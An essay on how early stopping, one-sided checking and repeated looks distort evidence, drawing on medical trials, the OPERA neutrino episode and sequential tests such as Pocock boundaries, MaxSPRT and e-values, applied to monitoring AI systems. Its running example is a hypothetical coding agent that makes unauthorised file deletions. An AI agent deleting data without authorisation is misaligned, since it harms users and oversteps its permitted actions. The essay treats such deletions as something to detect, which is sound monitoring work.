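Medicine has the best evidence of how far early stopping can distort a result. Doctors sometimes end a trial early because the treatment already seems to work. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 such trials with 424 trials that addressed the same 63 questions and did not stop early. On average, the relative risk (the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it) in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 0.77. If the other trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped trials would typically show a reduction of about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the trials that did not stop early showed no significant benefit when pooled.

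The large differences occurred in stopped trials with fewer than 500 events, such as deaths or strokes. Once the researchers took the number of events into account, having a formal stopping rule made no detectable difference. A good stopping rule limits how often a trial claims a benefit that does not exist, but it does not make the estimate accurate at the moment of stopping, when the data have just reached an unusually high point.

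Several statisticians thought the comparison was unfair. Goodman, Berry and Wittes (2010), in the letter *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, argued that trials with large effects are the ones that stop early, so separating them from the rest was bound to produce a difference. They added that the bias from early stopping is negligible when averaged over all trials. Berry, Carlin and Connor likened the method to assigning patients to the treatment group after seeing who had done well. Bassler's group replied that the ratio was still 0.85 when the benchmark included the stopped trials, and that the best estimate might lie between 0.71 and 0.85.

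The critics are right that 0.71 measures selection as well as stopping, and someone who can average many trials need not worry much about the ones stopped early. But a company with a new release has only one early result, and the two sides largely agree about that situation. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming, who also objected, accept that a trial stopped early for benefit tends to overestimate it, but they consider the problem modest and easy to correct with existing methods. Bassler, Montori and colleagues (2013), in *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit*, still maintain that the overestimate may be large when events are few. Six deletions are far fewer than 500 events. If the company stopped counting because of the sixth, it should expect the true increase to be smaller than threefold, for much the same reason that results selected for being high tend to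 exaggerate.

Ellenberg and colleagues also point out that stopping a trial early may be right even if it makes the estimate worse, because continuing can mean withholding a treatment that saves lives. Similarly, after six deletions, the company may have good reason to stop the agent from deleting anything else, but it should include a warning when it quotes the resulting estimate.

### Checking only one kind of result

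Now suppose a team has finished collecting data and must decide which results to check. It has tested 1,000 behaviours of an AI system, of which 100 are unsafe. The test gives the wrong verdict on 20% of unsafe behaviours and 20% of safe ones, so it flags 80 of the unsafe behaviours, misses 20, and wrongly flags 180 of the 900 safe ones. The team has 260 alarms and 740 reassuring results. It can have an expert review any of them, and we assume for simplicity that the expert is always right.

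| What the expert reviews | Reviews needed | Behaviours reported as unsafe | False alarms left | Missed hazards left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 260 | 180 | 20 |
| Only the alarms | 260 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Only the reassuring results | 740 | 280 | 180 | 0 |
| A random half of all results | 500 | about 180 | about 90 | about 10 |

If the expert reviews only the alarms, the team reports 80 unsafe behaviours, all of them real. An audit of that list would find no mistakes, because all 20 remaining errors are unsafe behaviours missing from it, which makes the system look safer than it is. If the expert reviews only the reassuring results, the team reports 280 unsafe behaviours, and all 180 remaining errors are false alarms that make the system look less safe than it is. A developer who distrusts bad news and a critic who distrusts good news could therefore publish figures from the same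 test that differ by a factor of 3.5, even if both reviews are honest and accurate.

Reviewing a random half leaves about 100 errors of both kinds, but the reviewed half is a fair sample, so it can be used to estimate the total number of unsafe behaviours. The expert will find about 50 in it, and doubling that gives an estimate of 100, the true total. Chance will typically move the estimate by about 10 in either direction. Neither one-sided review allows such an estimate, because each leaves one group of results unexamined.

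Changes in checking can also create a trend. Suppose a company reported 260 unsafe behaviours in its first quarter without reviewing any alarms, then hired an expert to review the alarms and reported 80 in its second. The figure would have fallen by more than two thirds without any change in the system. AISI avoided one-sided checking in its hacking test by reviewing all 122 runs after a single alert.

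### Why unwelcome results get a longer look

In 1992, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed that people tend to check unwelcome results for longer than welcome ones. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* reproduces the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of their experiments. Volunteers put saliva on a test strip that would supposedly detect a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some were told that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People for whom the unchanged strip was bad news watched it for much longer before accepting the result.

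In another experiment, volunteers judged a student's intelligence from cards that they turned over one at a time. The cards reflected badly on the student's intelligence, and volunteers could stop once they reached a firm conclusion. Those who disliked the student stopped sooner than those who liked the student.

People who waited in the first experiment may have been responding sensibly to a surprising result, not thinking wishfully. Most healthy people have good reason to think they do not have a rare deficiency, so a strip that indicates one is more likely to be faulty or slow. This explanation works less well for the student, because liking someone is weak evidence of their intelligence. The experiments also involved individuals with only a few minutes to spend, so a company with written review procedures may do better. It may also do worse, because its staff have salaries and launch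 dates at stake.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on reasoning and AI risk, describes the same habit in *Motivated Stopping and Motivating Continuation*. Because gathering evidence takes resources, people have to decide when they have enough, and bias can affect that decision as well as how they weigh the evidence. People engage in *motivated stopping* when they end the search because they like the current conclusion, and in *motivated continuation* when they call for more evidence because they dislike the conclusion the evidence supports. His historical example is the statistician R. A. Fisher, who insisted that nobody had established a causal link between smoking and lung cancer. Fisher was a smoker and a paid consultant to tobacco firms, and Yudkowsky suggests that this may have given him a motive to find the existing evidence insufficient.

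The example is speculative, like any claim about a hidden motive, and a motive does not show that an argument is wrong. Yudkowsky's practical advice is more useful because it concerns the evidence that someone has not gathered. He suspects motivated stopping when someone settles on a comfortable answer while plenty of evidence is still quick and easy to gather, and motivated continuation when someone facing an uncomfortable answer asks for evidence that takes a lot of work to gather and cannot arrive soon.

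The coding-agent company could do either. It might read three of the six records, find a careless user in each, and close the case without spending the hour needed to read the other three. Or it might read all six, find them genuine, and want another two quarters of data before restricting anything, when it could rerun the same tasks on the old version this week. Neither would prove bad faith, but in either case there is reason to do the quick check first.

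Optional stopping raises the false alarm rate even when nobody wants a particular result. The 14.5% rate for continuous watching is the same for an engineer who hopes to find a problem, an engineer who dreads finding one, and an automated script. A company therefore cannot rule out optional stopping by showing that its staff were impartial.

### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011, the physicists running OPERA, an underground detector at Gran Sasso in Italy, announced that neutrinos seemed to be travelling slightly faster than light. The particles came from CERN, the European physics laboratory, about 730 km away. CERN (2011) reported that the result was based on more than 15,000 neutrino events and put the speed 20 parts per million above that of light, equivalent to arriving about 60 nanoseconds early. OPERA's spokesperson said that many months of cross-checks had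 found no instrumental fault that could explain it. In the autumn the team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses from CERN and got the same result from about 20 neutrinos.

The corrected version of the team's paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011), reports a timing fault that they found later. An 8.3 km optical fibre carries the time signal from the surface to the detector's clock. In December 2011 the team measured the delay in this fibre and found it was 73 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. By mid-February they had traced the difference to a badly connected optical cable. The extra delay made the neutrinos appear to arrive too soon, and it had affected the data since 2008.

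The team also found that an oscillator in the detector's clock was running slightly off its specified frequency. That error worked in the opposite direction, by up to 74 nanoseconds depending on when in the clock's cycle a neutrino arrived. With both corrections, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, which is within the margin of error. *Bad wiring could be behind superluminal neutrino result* (Physics Today, 2012), a summary of the first press report, attributed the whole 60 nanoseconds to the loose connection, but the eventual explanation involved both errors.

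Other measurements settled the question. ICARUS, a neighbouring detector with its own timing system, had recorded seven neutrinos, all travelling at speeds consistent with that of light. A later OPERA paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012), reports that in a May 2012 run the neutrinos' arrival time differed from that expected at light speed by 0.6 nanoseconds, with an uncertainty of about 3 nanoseconds.

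Nobody can be sure whether anyone would have looked for the loose cable if the neutrinos had appeared to travel at the normal speed. Adam and colleagues describe the December measurements as a check on whether the timing had stayed stable, and such a check might have happened anyway. But the fault had been in the data for about three years, and the team found it only after getting a result that few physicists believed. When the normal speed was confirmed, CERN's research director said it was "what we all expected deep down", so getting that speed at first would have given people much less reason to search the timing system.

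The faults could also have produced an ordinary speed. The delay from the bad connection depended on how much light got through. If the connector had been a little less loose, the two errors could have roughly cancelled, and OPERA would have published the expected result with two faults in its clock. Similarly, an AI test might miss some failures and count others that didn't happen. If the total is close to last year's, few people will look for either fault.

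### Surprising claims and one-sided searches

It was still reasonable for OPERA's physicists to search hard. A surprising claim needs better evidence than an expected one because it was less probable beforehand, and the coding-agent company can calculate how much better. Six or more deletions in 10,000 sessions are about 13 times as probable if the rate has doubled as they are if it has not changed (21.5% against 1.7%). Suppose these are the only two possibilities. If the company thought beforehand that a doubling was as likely as not, it should now be about 93% confident that the rate has doubled. If it had good reason to expect a doubling in only one release out of 100, it should be about 12% confident and ask for more data.

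A strict standard of evidence does not justify looking for errors in one direction only. The standard determines how much data the company needs before it believes in a doubling, but a one-sided search changes the data. If the company re-examines the six deletions for hidden authorisations but never checks whether the log wrongly recorded other deletions as authorised, the count can only go down. The company will then have applied its scepticism twice, first by pushing the count in the direction it expected and again by holding that count to a strict standard.

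OPERA's search for errors was more even. In February 2012, while the cause of the anomaly was still uncertain, the team disclosed two possible faults, one in a cable and one in an oscillator. Correcting for the oscillator fault would have made the anomaly larger. The new measurements scheduled for May could also have either supported the anomaly or counted against it.

A better argument for uneven checking is that it's inefficient to spend an expert's time on reassuring results when nearly all of them are correct. In the example of 1,000 behaviours, 180 of the 260 alarms (69%) are wrong, compared with only 20 of the 740 reassuring results (2.7%). Reviewing an alarm is therefore about 26 times as likely to turn up an error as reviewing a reassuring result.

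One answer to the efficiency argument is that the two errors may not do equal harm. If missing a hazard does 26 times as much harm as a false alarm, reviewing a reassuring result is worth about as much as reviewing an alarm. But the argument is partly right, and a company can act on it and still estimate the total number of hazards. The expert could review all 260 alarms and a random 240 of the 740 reassuring results, which is still 500 reviews. She would confirm the 80 true alarms and find six or seven missed hazards. Scaling those up to all 740 reassuring results gives about 20, so the estimated total is again 100. This estimate would typically be off by about 6 through chance, compared with about 10 when she reviews a random half of everything.

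A company can check some results more than others, as long as every result has some known chance of review and the company allows for those chances in its estimate. Giving one group no chance of review ruins the estimate. The method also needs hazards that are common enough to turn up in a sample, and unauthorised deletions are too rare.

### Checking before anyone knows the answer

People can check results unevenly only if they know them before deciding how hard to check. Particle physicists often remove that knowledge with *blind analysis*, which Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes as performing a measurement without looking at the answer. In one method, software adds a secret random number to the result. The researchers can still compare runs, look for faults and see how much each correction changes the outcome, but they cannot see whether a correction brings it closer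 to the value they expect. They remove the secret number only when they have finished the analysis, and then accept whatever result appears.

The physicist Richard Feynman used to tell a story about measurements of the electron's charge. Robert Millikan's early value was slightly too low, and later values crept up gradually instead of jumping to the right one. According to Feynman, researchers who got a number well above Millikan's searched for a reason it must be wrong, while those who got a number close to his did not look so hard. Edge's *Blind Analysis* makes the general point that checking unexpected results more closely exposes their errors but leaves errors in expected results undetected, which is most dangerous when the expectation itself is wrong.

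It is less certain how much this bias has distorted real measurements. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, claim only "at least circumstantial evidence" that it affected past results. Published values that cluster around an accepted one may reflect this bias, but they may also reflect errors shared by researchers who use the same equipment or methods. The case for blinding holds either way, because it usually adds little to the work of an experiment. The astrophysicist Saul Perlmutter and his colleagues have used blinding to measure supernovae since 2003, and he and the psychologist Robert MacCoun have argued that other fields should adopt it.

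The coding-agent company could blind its review in an afternoon. Someone outside the review team mixes the six records from the new version with suspected deletions from the old one, and removes dates and version names. The reviewers then apply the case definition to every record. They will have to decide unclear cases, such as whether deleting a temporary file that the agent itself created should count. If they knew that these cases all came from the new version, they might judge them leniently, or strictly if they already distrusted it. Blinding means they choose a rule without knowing which version it favours. The outsider restores the labels once the reviewers have finished.

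Blinding is more limited here than in a physics laboratory. Reviewers may recognise the new version from its writing style, and somebody has to see live results with the labels on so that they can step in if an agent is destroying data. Clinical trials often meet this second need with a separate monitoring committee, which sees the accumulating results while the people running the trial do not. A company can likewise let one group respond to incidents and another decide which ones count, although a small firm may not have enough people for two groups.

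Blinding also does not find a fault that nobody thinks to look for. Adding a secret number to OPERA's result would not have revealed the loose cable. But people who do not know the result have to choose their checks by considering what could go wrong with the apparatus. It would have been reasonable to check a fibre delay that nobody had measured since 2007, whatever the neutrinos' measured speed.

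## Statistical tests for evidence that is examined repeatedly

An engineer who checks the deletion log repeatedly from the first day, applying an ordinary 5% test each time, has about a 14.5% chance of a false alarm within 10,000 sessions. She can keep checking if she uses a test that holds the false alarm rate at 5% over many looks. Several such tests exist, and the choice depends mostly on how much the company can decide in advance.

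If the company knows when it will check the data, for example after every 10,000 sessions, it can use the group sequential boundaries used in clinical trials. If it wants to test after every new report, up to a set amount of use, the methods used in vaccine surveillance fit better. If nobody knows when the checks will happen or when monitoring will end, the company needs an e-value. All of these are worse at detecting a real problem than a single test at the end.

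### Looks planned in advance

A group sequential boundary is a list of thresholds, one for each planned look at the data, that together keep the false alarm rate at the intended level. In 1977, the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using the same threshold at every look. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very strict and relaxes with each look.

The table shows both boundaries for five equally spaced looks and an overall false alarm rate of 5%, counting only increases. Pocock's threshold comes from SISCER's *Lecture 4*, course notes from a summer institute at the University of Washington. O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds come from *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983) and are converted here to p-values. The counts apply these thresholds to the coding agent, whose baseline rate is 2 deletions per 10,000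 sessions.

| Sessions so far | Pocock: p-value needed | Pocock: deletions needed | O'Brien-Fleming: p-value needed | O'Brien-Fleming: deletions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.69% | 6 | 0.0045% | 11 |
| 20,000 | 1.69% | 10 | 0.28% | 12 |
| 30,000 | 1.69% | 13 | 1.2% | 13 |
| 40,000 | 1.69% | 16 | 2.5% | 15 |
| 50,000 | 1.69% | 18 | 4.0% | 17 |

Six deletions at the first look have a p-value of 1.66%, which just crosses Pocock's boundary but is far from crossing O'Brien and Fleming's. Whether they raise an alarm therefore depends on which boundary the company recorded before the release. If it chooses after seeing the count, neither boundary guarantees the planned false-alarm rate. Medical trials usually set the one-sided rate at 2.5%. At that level, SISCER gives p-value thresholds of 0.79% at every look for Pocock's boundary, and 0.00025%, 0.06%, 0.42%, 1.13% and 2.07% at the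 five looks for O'Brien and Fleming's. The company would then need seven deletions at the first look to raise an alarm, even with Pocock's boundary.

Trial statisticians tend to prefer O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, and SISCER reports that Pocock recommends against his own. One reason is that staff may still misunderstand the protocol early in a trial, which makes early results less reliable. Another is that Pocock's strict final threshold requires larger trials. But these boundaries were designed to show that a treatment works, where waiting for the final look is often acceptable. A company looking for harm has more reason to want an early alarm. If the deletion rate has tripled, Pocock's boundary has a 55% chance of catching it at the first look, compared with 4% for O'Brien and Fleming's.

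Both boundaries require the company to fix the number of looks and their spacing. Lan and DeMets removed this requirement. Before the data arrive, the company chooses a *spending function*, which states how much of the 5% false alarm rate it may have used by any given share of the planned exposure. A function that resembles Pocock's boundary uses 62% of the 5% by the halfway point, and one that resembles O'Brien and Fleming's uses about 11%. The simplest function uses the 5% evenly, so a company that planned for 50,000 sessions but first looks at 12,000 may use 1.2 percentage points, and would need seven deletions to raise the alarm. The threshold at each later look depends on the looks so far, and the company doesn't need to know how many more there will be.

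The timing of the looks still must not depend on the results. An engineer who schedules an extra look because a sixth deletion has just come in breaks this condition, as SISCER's notes make clear. The method also assumes that earlier data do not change, which *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls the "anchoring assumption". Incident logs often violate this assumption. If two users wait a month to report deletions from the first week, the count that the company tested at its first look was too low, and the budget it spent on that look no longer matches the data.

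### Continuous surveillance

Abraham Wald published the *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT) in 1945. After each observation, the tester divides the probability of the data under one hypothesis by their probability under another, and stops when this *likelihood ratio* reaches an upper or lower limit. For a false alarm rate of 5% and a 20% chance of missing a real increase, Wald's approximate limits are 16 and 0.21.

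Suppose the coding-agent company wants to know whether the deletion rate has doubled. If it has seen k deletions when the old rate would have produced m on average, the likelihood ratio is 2^k × e^(−m). Six deletions in 10,000 sessions give a ratio of 8.7, so the company keeps monitoring. If the first 7,800 sessions had contained no deletions, the ratio would have fallen to 0.21, and the company could have stopped with evidence against a doubling. The boundaries in the table have no lower limit that would allow this.

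The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network in which the CDC and several US health insurers monitor vaccine side effects, adopted the SPRT in the early 2000s so it could test its data every week. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, its researchers borrowed the method from engineers who used it to monitor industrial production. But the SPRT requires researchers to choose a specific increase to test for, and nobody knows in advance whether a new vaccine will double the risk of seizures or raise it by a fifth.

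The *maximised* version, MaxSPRT, uses whichever increase fits the data best. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes the procedure. At each look, the analyst estimates the rate from the data so far and calculates the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between that estimate and the baseline, counting it as zero if the estimate is no higher than the baseline. The analyst raises an alarm if the result exceeds a critical value, calculated beforehand from the planned number of looks and the expected amount of data. For counts like the deletions, the logarithm is k × ln(k/m) − (k − m), which for six deletions is 2.59. If the company planned to test after every deletion until it reached 50,000 sessions, the critical value would be about 3.5, so six deletions would not be enough to raise an alarm, but seven would.

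MaxSPRT has been tested on drugs whose risks were already known. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes one such test, in which Brown and colleagues applied it to six years of records from about eight million insured people. It detected the known risks of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm for two control drugs. Two controls are too few to estimate a false alarm rate, but the result suggests that the method can find real risks in routine records. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* reports that researchers in Korea have more recently used it for monthly checks on COVID-19 vaccines.

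An alarm from this kind of surveillance is only a preliminary signal. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* points out that early samples are usually too small to adjust for differences between vaccinated people and the comparison group, and recommends a larger study afterwards.

### Evidence as winnings from a bet

Suppose anyone at the company may open the dashboard at any time, for any reason, and nobody knows when the monitoring will end. An *e-value* is a number calculated from the data whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis, here that nothing has changed, is true. An *e-process* is a running series of such numbers that keeps this property no matter when someone decides to stop.

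An e-process is usually explained as a bet. An engineer starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the deletion rate is unchanged. The odds are fair if the claim is true, so she can't expect to make money, however she bets and whenever she quits. If she turns her $1 into $20, either she was lucky or the claim is false. *Ville's inequality* limits how likely such luck is. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that an e-process ever reaches c is at most 1/c. An alarm at 20 therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, even if the engineer checks after every session indefinitely.

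The likelihood ratio from Wald's test is an e-process when the baseline is known. To test whether the deletion rate has tripled, the company compares two Poisson probabilities. The probability of k deletions is e^(−m) × m^k / k! at the old rate and e^(−3m) × (3m)^k / k! at the tripled rate. Dividing the second by the first leaves

3^k × e^(−2m).

Its expected value at the old rate is the sum, over all k, of this ratio times the old probability. Each product equals the tripled-rate probability of that k, and those probabilities sum to 1, so the bet is fair. The engineer's money triples with each deletion, and she loses about a third of it over every 1,000 sessions without one.

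With six deletions where two were expected, the e-value is 729 × 0.0183, or about 13.4. This is below the 20 needed for a 5% false alarm rate, even though the p-value for a single planned test was 0.017. The reciprocal of an e-value is a p-value that allows for any number of looks. Here it is 0.075, which is higher than 0.017 because the company did not plan its looks.

Timing also matters, because Ville's inequality applies to the highest value the e-process ever reaches. If the sixth deletion came before about session 9,000, the e-process was above 20 at that point, which justified the alarm. If the sixth deletion came at the end, a seventh within about the next 1,700 sessions would be enough to justify the alarm.

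The e-value of 13.4 is valid only if the company chose to test for a tripled rate before it saw the data. That is doubtful here, since six deletions is exactly three times the expected two. If the company picked the increase that best fit the count, it calculated the MaxSPRT ratio, which is also 13.4 (the exponential of 2.59), and must use MaxSPRT's higher critical value. It is safer to name several increases in advance and average their e-values, since the average is also an e-value. Giving equal weight to a doubled, tripled and fivefold rate, the six deletions yield (8.7 + 13.4 + 5.2) / 3, or about 9.1. This is weaker evidence, but it protects the company against guessing the size of the increase wrong. An e-value for a tripled rate alone will almost certainly shrink in the long run unless the true rate is more than about 1.8 times the baseline.

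### A range that stays valid

The same method can produce a range of plausible deletion rates, called a *confidence sequence*. The company runs an e-process against every possible rate and keeps the rates whose e-process is still below 20. The range updates with every session, and the probability that it ever excludes the true rate is at most 5%. An ordinary 95% interval limits the probability of excluding the true rate to 5% only at one sample size chosen beforehand.

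For the six deletions, the ordinary interval runs from about 2.2 to 13.1 per 10,000 sessions, which excludes the old rate of 2. A confidence sequence that weights all possible rates by an exponential distribution with a mean of 2, giving most weight to low rates, runs from about 1.2 to 16.9, which includes the old rate. The company can quote this second range in a report even if the sixth deletion prompted the report.

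### Forty categories again

None of these methods corrects for watching many kinds of failure at once. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) describes the simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests and works however the tests are related. For 40 categories, a p-value must be below 0.00125, or an e-value above 800. In the first 10,000 sessions, meeting these thresholds takes eight deletions for a single planned test and ten for the e-value against a tripled rate.

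Dividing the 5% equally among the 40 categories uses much of it on failures that hardly matter. Before release, the company could instead reserve half of the 5% for unauthorised deletions and divide the rest among the other 39 categories. Six deletions at a single planned look would then be enough to raise an alarm, because the p-value of 0.017 is below 0.025. Each of the other categories would need nine incidents instead of eight, which seems reasonable if deletions do the most damage.

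A company that only wants a list of problems to investigate may accept some false entries. It can then control the *false discovery rate*, which Patra and Jha define as the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. The standard method ranks the categories by p-value and allows the j-th smallest to be as high as j × 0.05 / 40. Deletions, with a p-value of 0.017, would make the list only if at least 13 other categories had p-values about as low or lower. That could happen after a release that made the agent worse at nearly everything.

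### Auditing an AI system with 20 questions

Researchers and companies often test an AI system by trying a few questions, asking more where it seems weak, and stopping when the case seems clear. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows what this kind of search can prove.

They define a *failure mode* as a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of use, such as 5%, and on which the system's average score falls below a set threshold. They then test two null hypotheses. The *model's null* is that no failure mode exists. The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's search strategy will find one within a set number of observations and keep sampling from it. Rejecting the model's null means that the system has a failure mode, while rejecting the auditor's null means only that the system passed this particular audit.

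In each round, the auditor chooses a group of inputs, draws a case from it and scores the system's answer. The result updates an e-process against the model's null hypothesis. Suppose the threshold is 85% accuracy and the auditor bets that accuracy in the chosen group is 60%. Each wrong answer multiplies the e-process by 0.40 / 0.15, or about 2.7, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.60 / 0.85, or about 0.7. If accuracy is 60%, the e-process grows from 1 to 20 after about 16 answers. If accuracy is 77%, even an auditor who bets on exactly that figure needs about 135 answers.

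Once the budget is used up, a second e-process starts against the auditor's null, and the audit ends when either process reaches 20. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of the auditor's null can do better than chance before the budget is used up, because an auditor who has found nothing might still find something with the remaining observations. The two processes don't need a Bonferroni correction, since the null hypotheses cannot both be true.

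The researchers first tried this on 448 graduate-level science questions. They simulated answers from a model that was worse at chemistry by varying amounts. An auditor that knew from the start where the weakness was could reject the null hypothesis for the model after 15 to 25 observations. Auditors that had to find the weakness themselves generally needed more. The best of these adjusted its bets as it learned and allowed for a slow start. Auditors that followed a fixed sampling plan often passed a faulty model. The researchers call this result mathematically correct but easy to mistake for evidence that the system is robust.

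The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The adaptive auditor used only the text of the notes and the category definitions, and it learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

The paper's figure of "as few as 20 observations" thus applies when the weakness is large and the auditor looks in the right place almost immediately. The coding agent's failure affects 6 sessions in 10,000, so it will probably not appear in 20 sessions unless the auditor can find a type of task on which the agent deletes files far more often. An adaptive audit also cannot measure how often the agent deletes files in ordinary use, because the auditor chose difficult cases.

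### What freedom to look costs

The table compares four ways of watching for a doubled deletion rate over 50,000 sessions. It uses the e-value for a doubled rate, checked at the same five points as the boundaries.

| Procedure | False alarm rate if nothing has changed | Chance of detecting a doubled rate by 30,000 sessions | Chance by 50,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | 4.9% | none | 84% |
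| O'Brien-Fleming | 3.3% | 42% | 79% |
| Pocock | 3.5% | 49% | 74% |
| E-value | 1.7% | 43% | 67% |

The single test is the most likely to detect the change, but the company must let the agent run for 50,000 sessions before it learns anything. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary is only five percentage points less likely to detect the change, and it offers a fair chance of an earlier alarm. The e-value is 17 points less likely to detect it, partly because it uses only a third of the permitted false alarm rate at these five looks. The rest covers looks the company did not take. In the simulation by Patra and Jha with 100 looks, an e-value procedure likewise produced false positives in 2.2% of studies, well under its 5% limit.

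I see little reason for a company that already holds weekly reviews to accept the e-value's weaker detection. The e-value is more useful to a company that can't enforce a schedule, or that expects outsiders to ask whether it stopped at a convenient moment. A company using the e-value can also keep collecting data after 50,000 sessions without any adjustment, whereas the other three procedures have used up their budget by then.

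### When the baseline moves

All the calculations so far assume that the old version's rate is still the right comparison, but that assumption can be badly wrong. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial run at the Vaccine Safety Datalink on two whooping cough vaccines, an older whole-cell type and a newer acellular type. Studies before licensing had led the researchers to expect more seizures after the older vaccine, but the data seemed to show fewer. The recorded seizure rate had changed over time, most likely because the participating sites had become better at collecting data, so children who received the newer vaccine were compared against records from a less thorough period.

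Running more sessions does not average out such an error in a sequential test, and with enough sessions even a small error can decide the result. Suppose the deletion rate was always 3 per 10,000, but the company estimated it at 2 because it missed some deletions. An e-process that bets on a doubled rate will then grow on average, and it is certain to reach 20 eventually even though the new version is no worse.

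Comparing both versions over the same period avoids much of this problem. Netflix engineers Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian described in 2022 how the company used anytime-valid tests in this way for software releases. A small share of traffic goes to the new software while a comparable share stays on the old. A sequential test compares the two continuously so that a faulty release can be stopped early. A busy evening or a change in error logging affects both groups, so it should not look like a fault in the new version.

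The coding-agent company could do the same by randomly assigning equal numbers of sessions to the old and new versions. If the versions are equally risky, each deletion is equally likely to come from either one, whatever the baseline is. If the company bets that the new version's deletion rate is three times the old one's, each deletion by the new version multiplies the stake by 1.5 and each deletion by the old version halves it. Six deletions by the new version and two by the old then give an e-value of 2.8. The e-value was 13.4 when the company assumed that it knew the baseline exactly, so much of the apparent strength of the original evidence came from that assumption.

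*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) uses a related method where no parallel comparison is available. When mortgage rates fall, more borrowers pay off their loans early, even if a bank's model still ranks borrowers correctly. Xu therefore takes the number of early repayments each month as given and tests only which loans were repaid early. On US mortgage data from January 2016 onwards, a monitor of the overall level raised an alarm in January 2018, while the test of whether the model's scores had become less informative never did. A company can similarly test whether deletions have shifted towards a particular type of task without knowing how many to expect in total, although it would miss an increase that affected every type equally.

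### Alarms in every run

E-values also depend on assumptions about how one observation relates to the next. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested what happens when those assumptions fail. They monitored systems that forecast quantities such as electricity use and road traffic and corrected themselves as new data arrived. The monitor was built to raise an alarm when the pattern of errors changed. Its 5% limit on false alarms required the error scores to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. All 135 runs raised an alarm, compared with the 7 or so expected if the scores had been exchangeable and the pattern had not changed.

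Real data do change, so some of those alarms may have been correct, and Han and Qu ran two controls to check. When they fed the monitor artificial scores in random order, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs, which suggests that the monitor worked. When they ran the whole self-correcting system on artificial data with no change in it, the alarm went off in all 60 runs. The system's own error scores therefore broke the condition without any change in the data, though this control does not show which part of the system was responsible. The false alarms also did damage, because each one triggered a correction. In one episode, the corrections made the forecast error about 12 times as large as it was without them.

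For the coding agent, the most likely form of dependence is still one user's faulty script. If it caused three of the six deletions, there are only four independent events, and the e-value falls from 13.4 to 1.5. Counting at most one deletion per user would remove this problem. Han and Qu also advise testing the monitor more broadly, as deployed, on data where nothing is wrong. The company could do this by replaying many stretches of the old version's log through its monitor. If far more than 5% of them set off the alarm, the guarantee doesn't hold for the company's data.

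### Whether the reason for stopping matters

Many Bayesian statisticians reject the premise of this discussion. They start with a *prior*, a probability for each hypothesis before the data arrive, and update it with the likelihood ratio. Here that ratio is 8.7, because six deletions are 8.7 times as probable at a doubled rate as at the old one. (The ratio of about 13 in the previous section was for six *or more*, whereas a Bayesian uses only the observed count.) If the two rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of a doubling is now about 90%. That probability is the same whether the company planned to stop at 10,000 sessions or stopped because the count looked high.

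The probability of collecting these data and then stopping is the probability of the data multiplied by the probability of stopping given the data. Only the first factor depends on the true deletion rate. The engineer who decided to stop could see the log but not the true rate, so the second factor is the same under both hypotheses and cancels when the probability under one hypothesis is divided by the probability under the other.

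This holds only if the decision to stop was based only on the recorded data. If the engineer stopped because a colleague had told her about further deletions that never reached the log, her decision carries information about the rate. The company must also analyse everything it collected. If it shows an outsider only the worst of 40 categories, the outsider has to allow for that selection, whatever statistical method they use. The result also depends on the model and the prior. Patra and Jha describe Bayesian probabilities as internally consistent but "only as good as those inputs".

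How far the two schools disagree depends on the prior. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that a Bayesian likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, has an expected value of 1 when the data come from the null hypothesis as the prior describes it. If the null hypothesis is a single known rate, such as exactly 2 per 10,000, the Bayes factor is an ordinary e-process. A Bayesian who waits for it to reach 20 then has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, and both schools can accept the result. If the company is unsure of the baseline and averages over several possible values, the 5% limit holds only on average over those values. If the true baseline is at the high end, the false alarm rate may exceed 5%.

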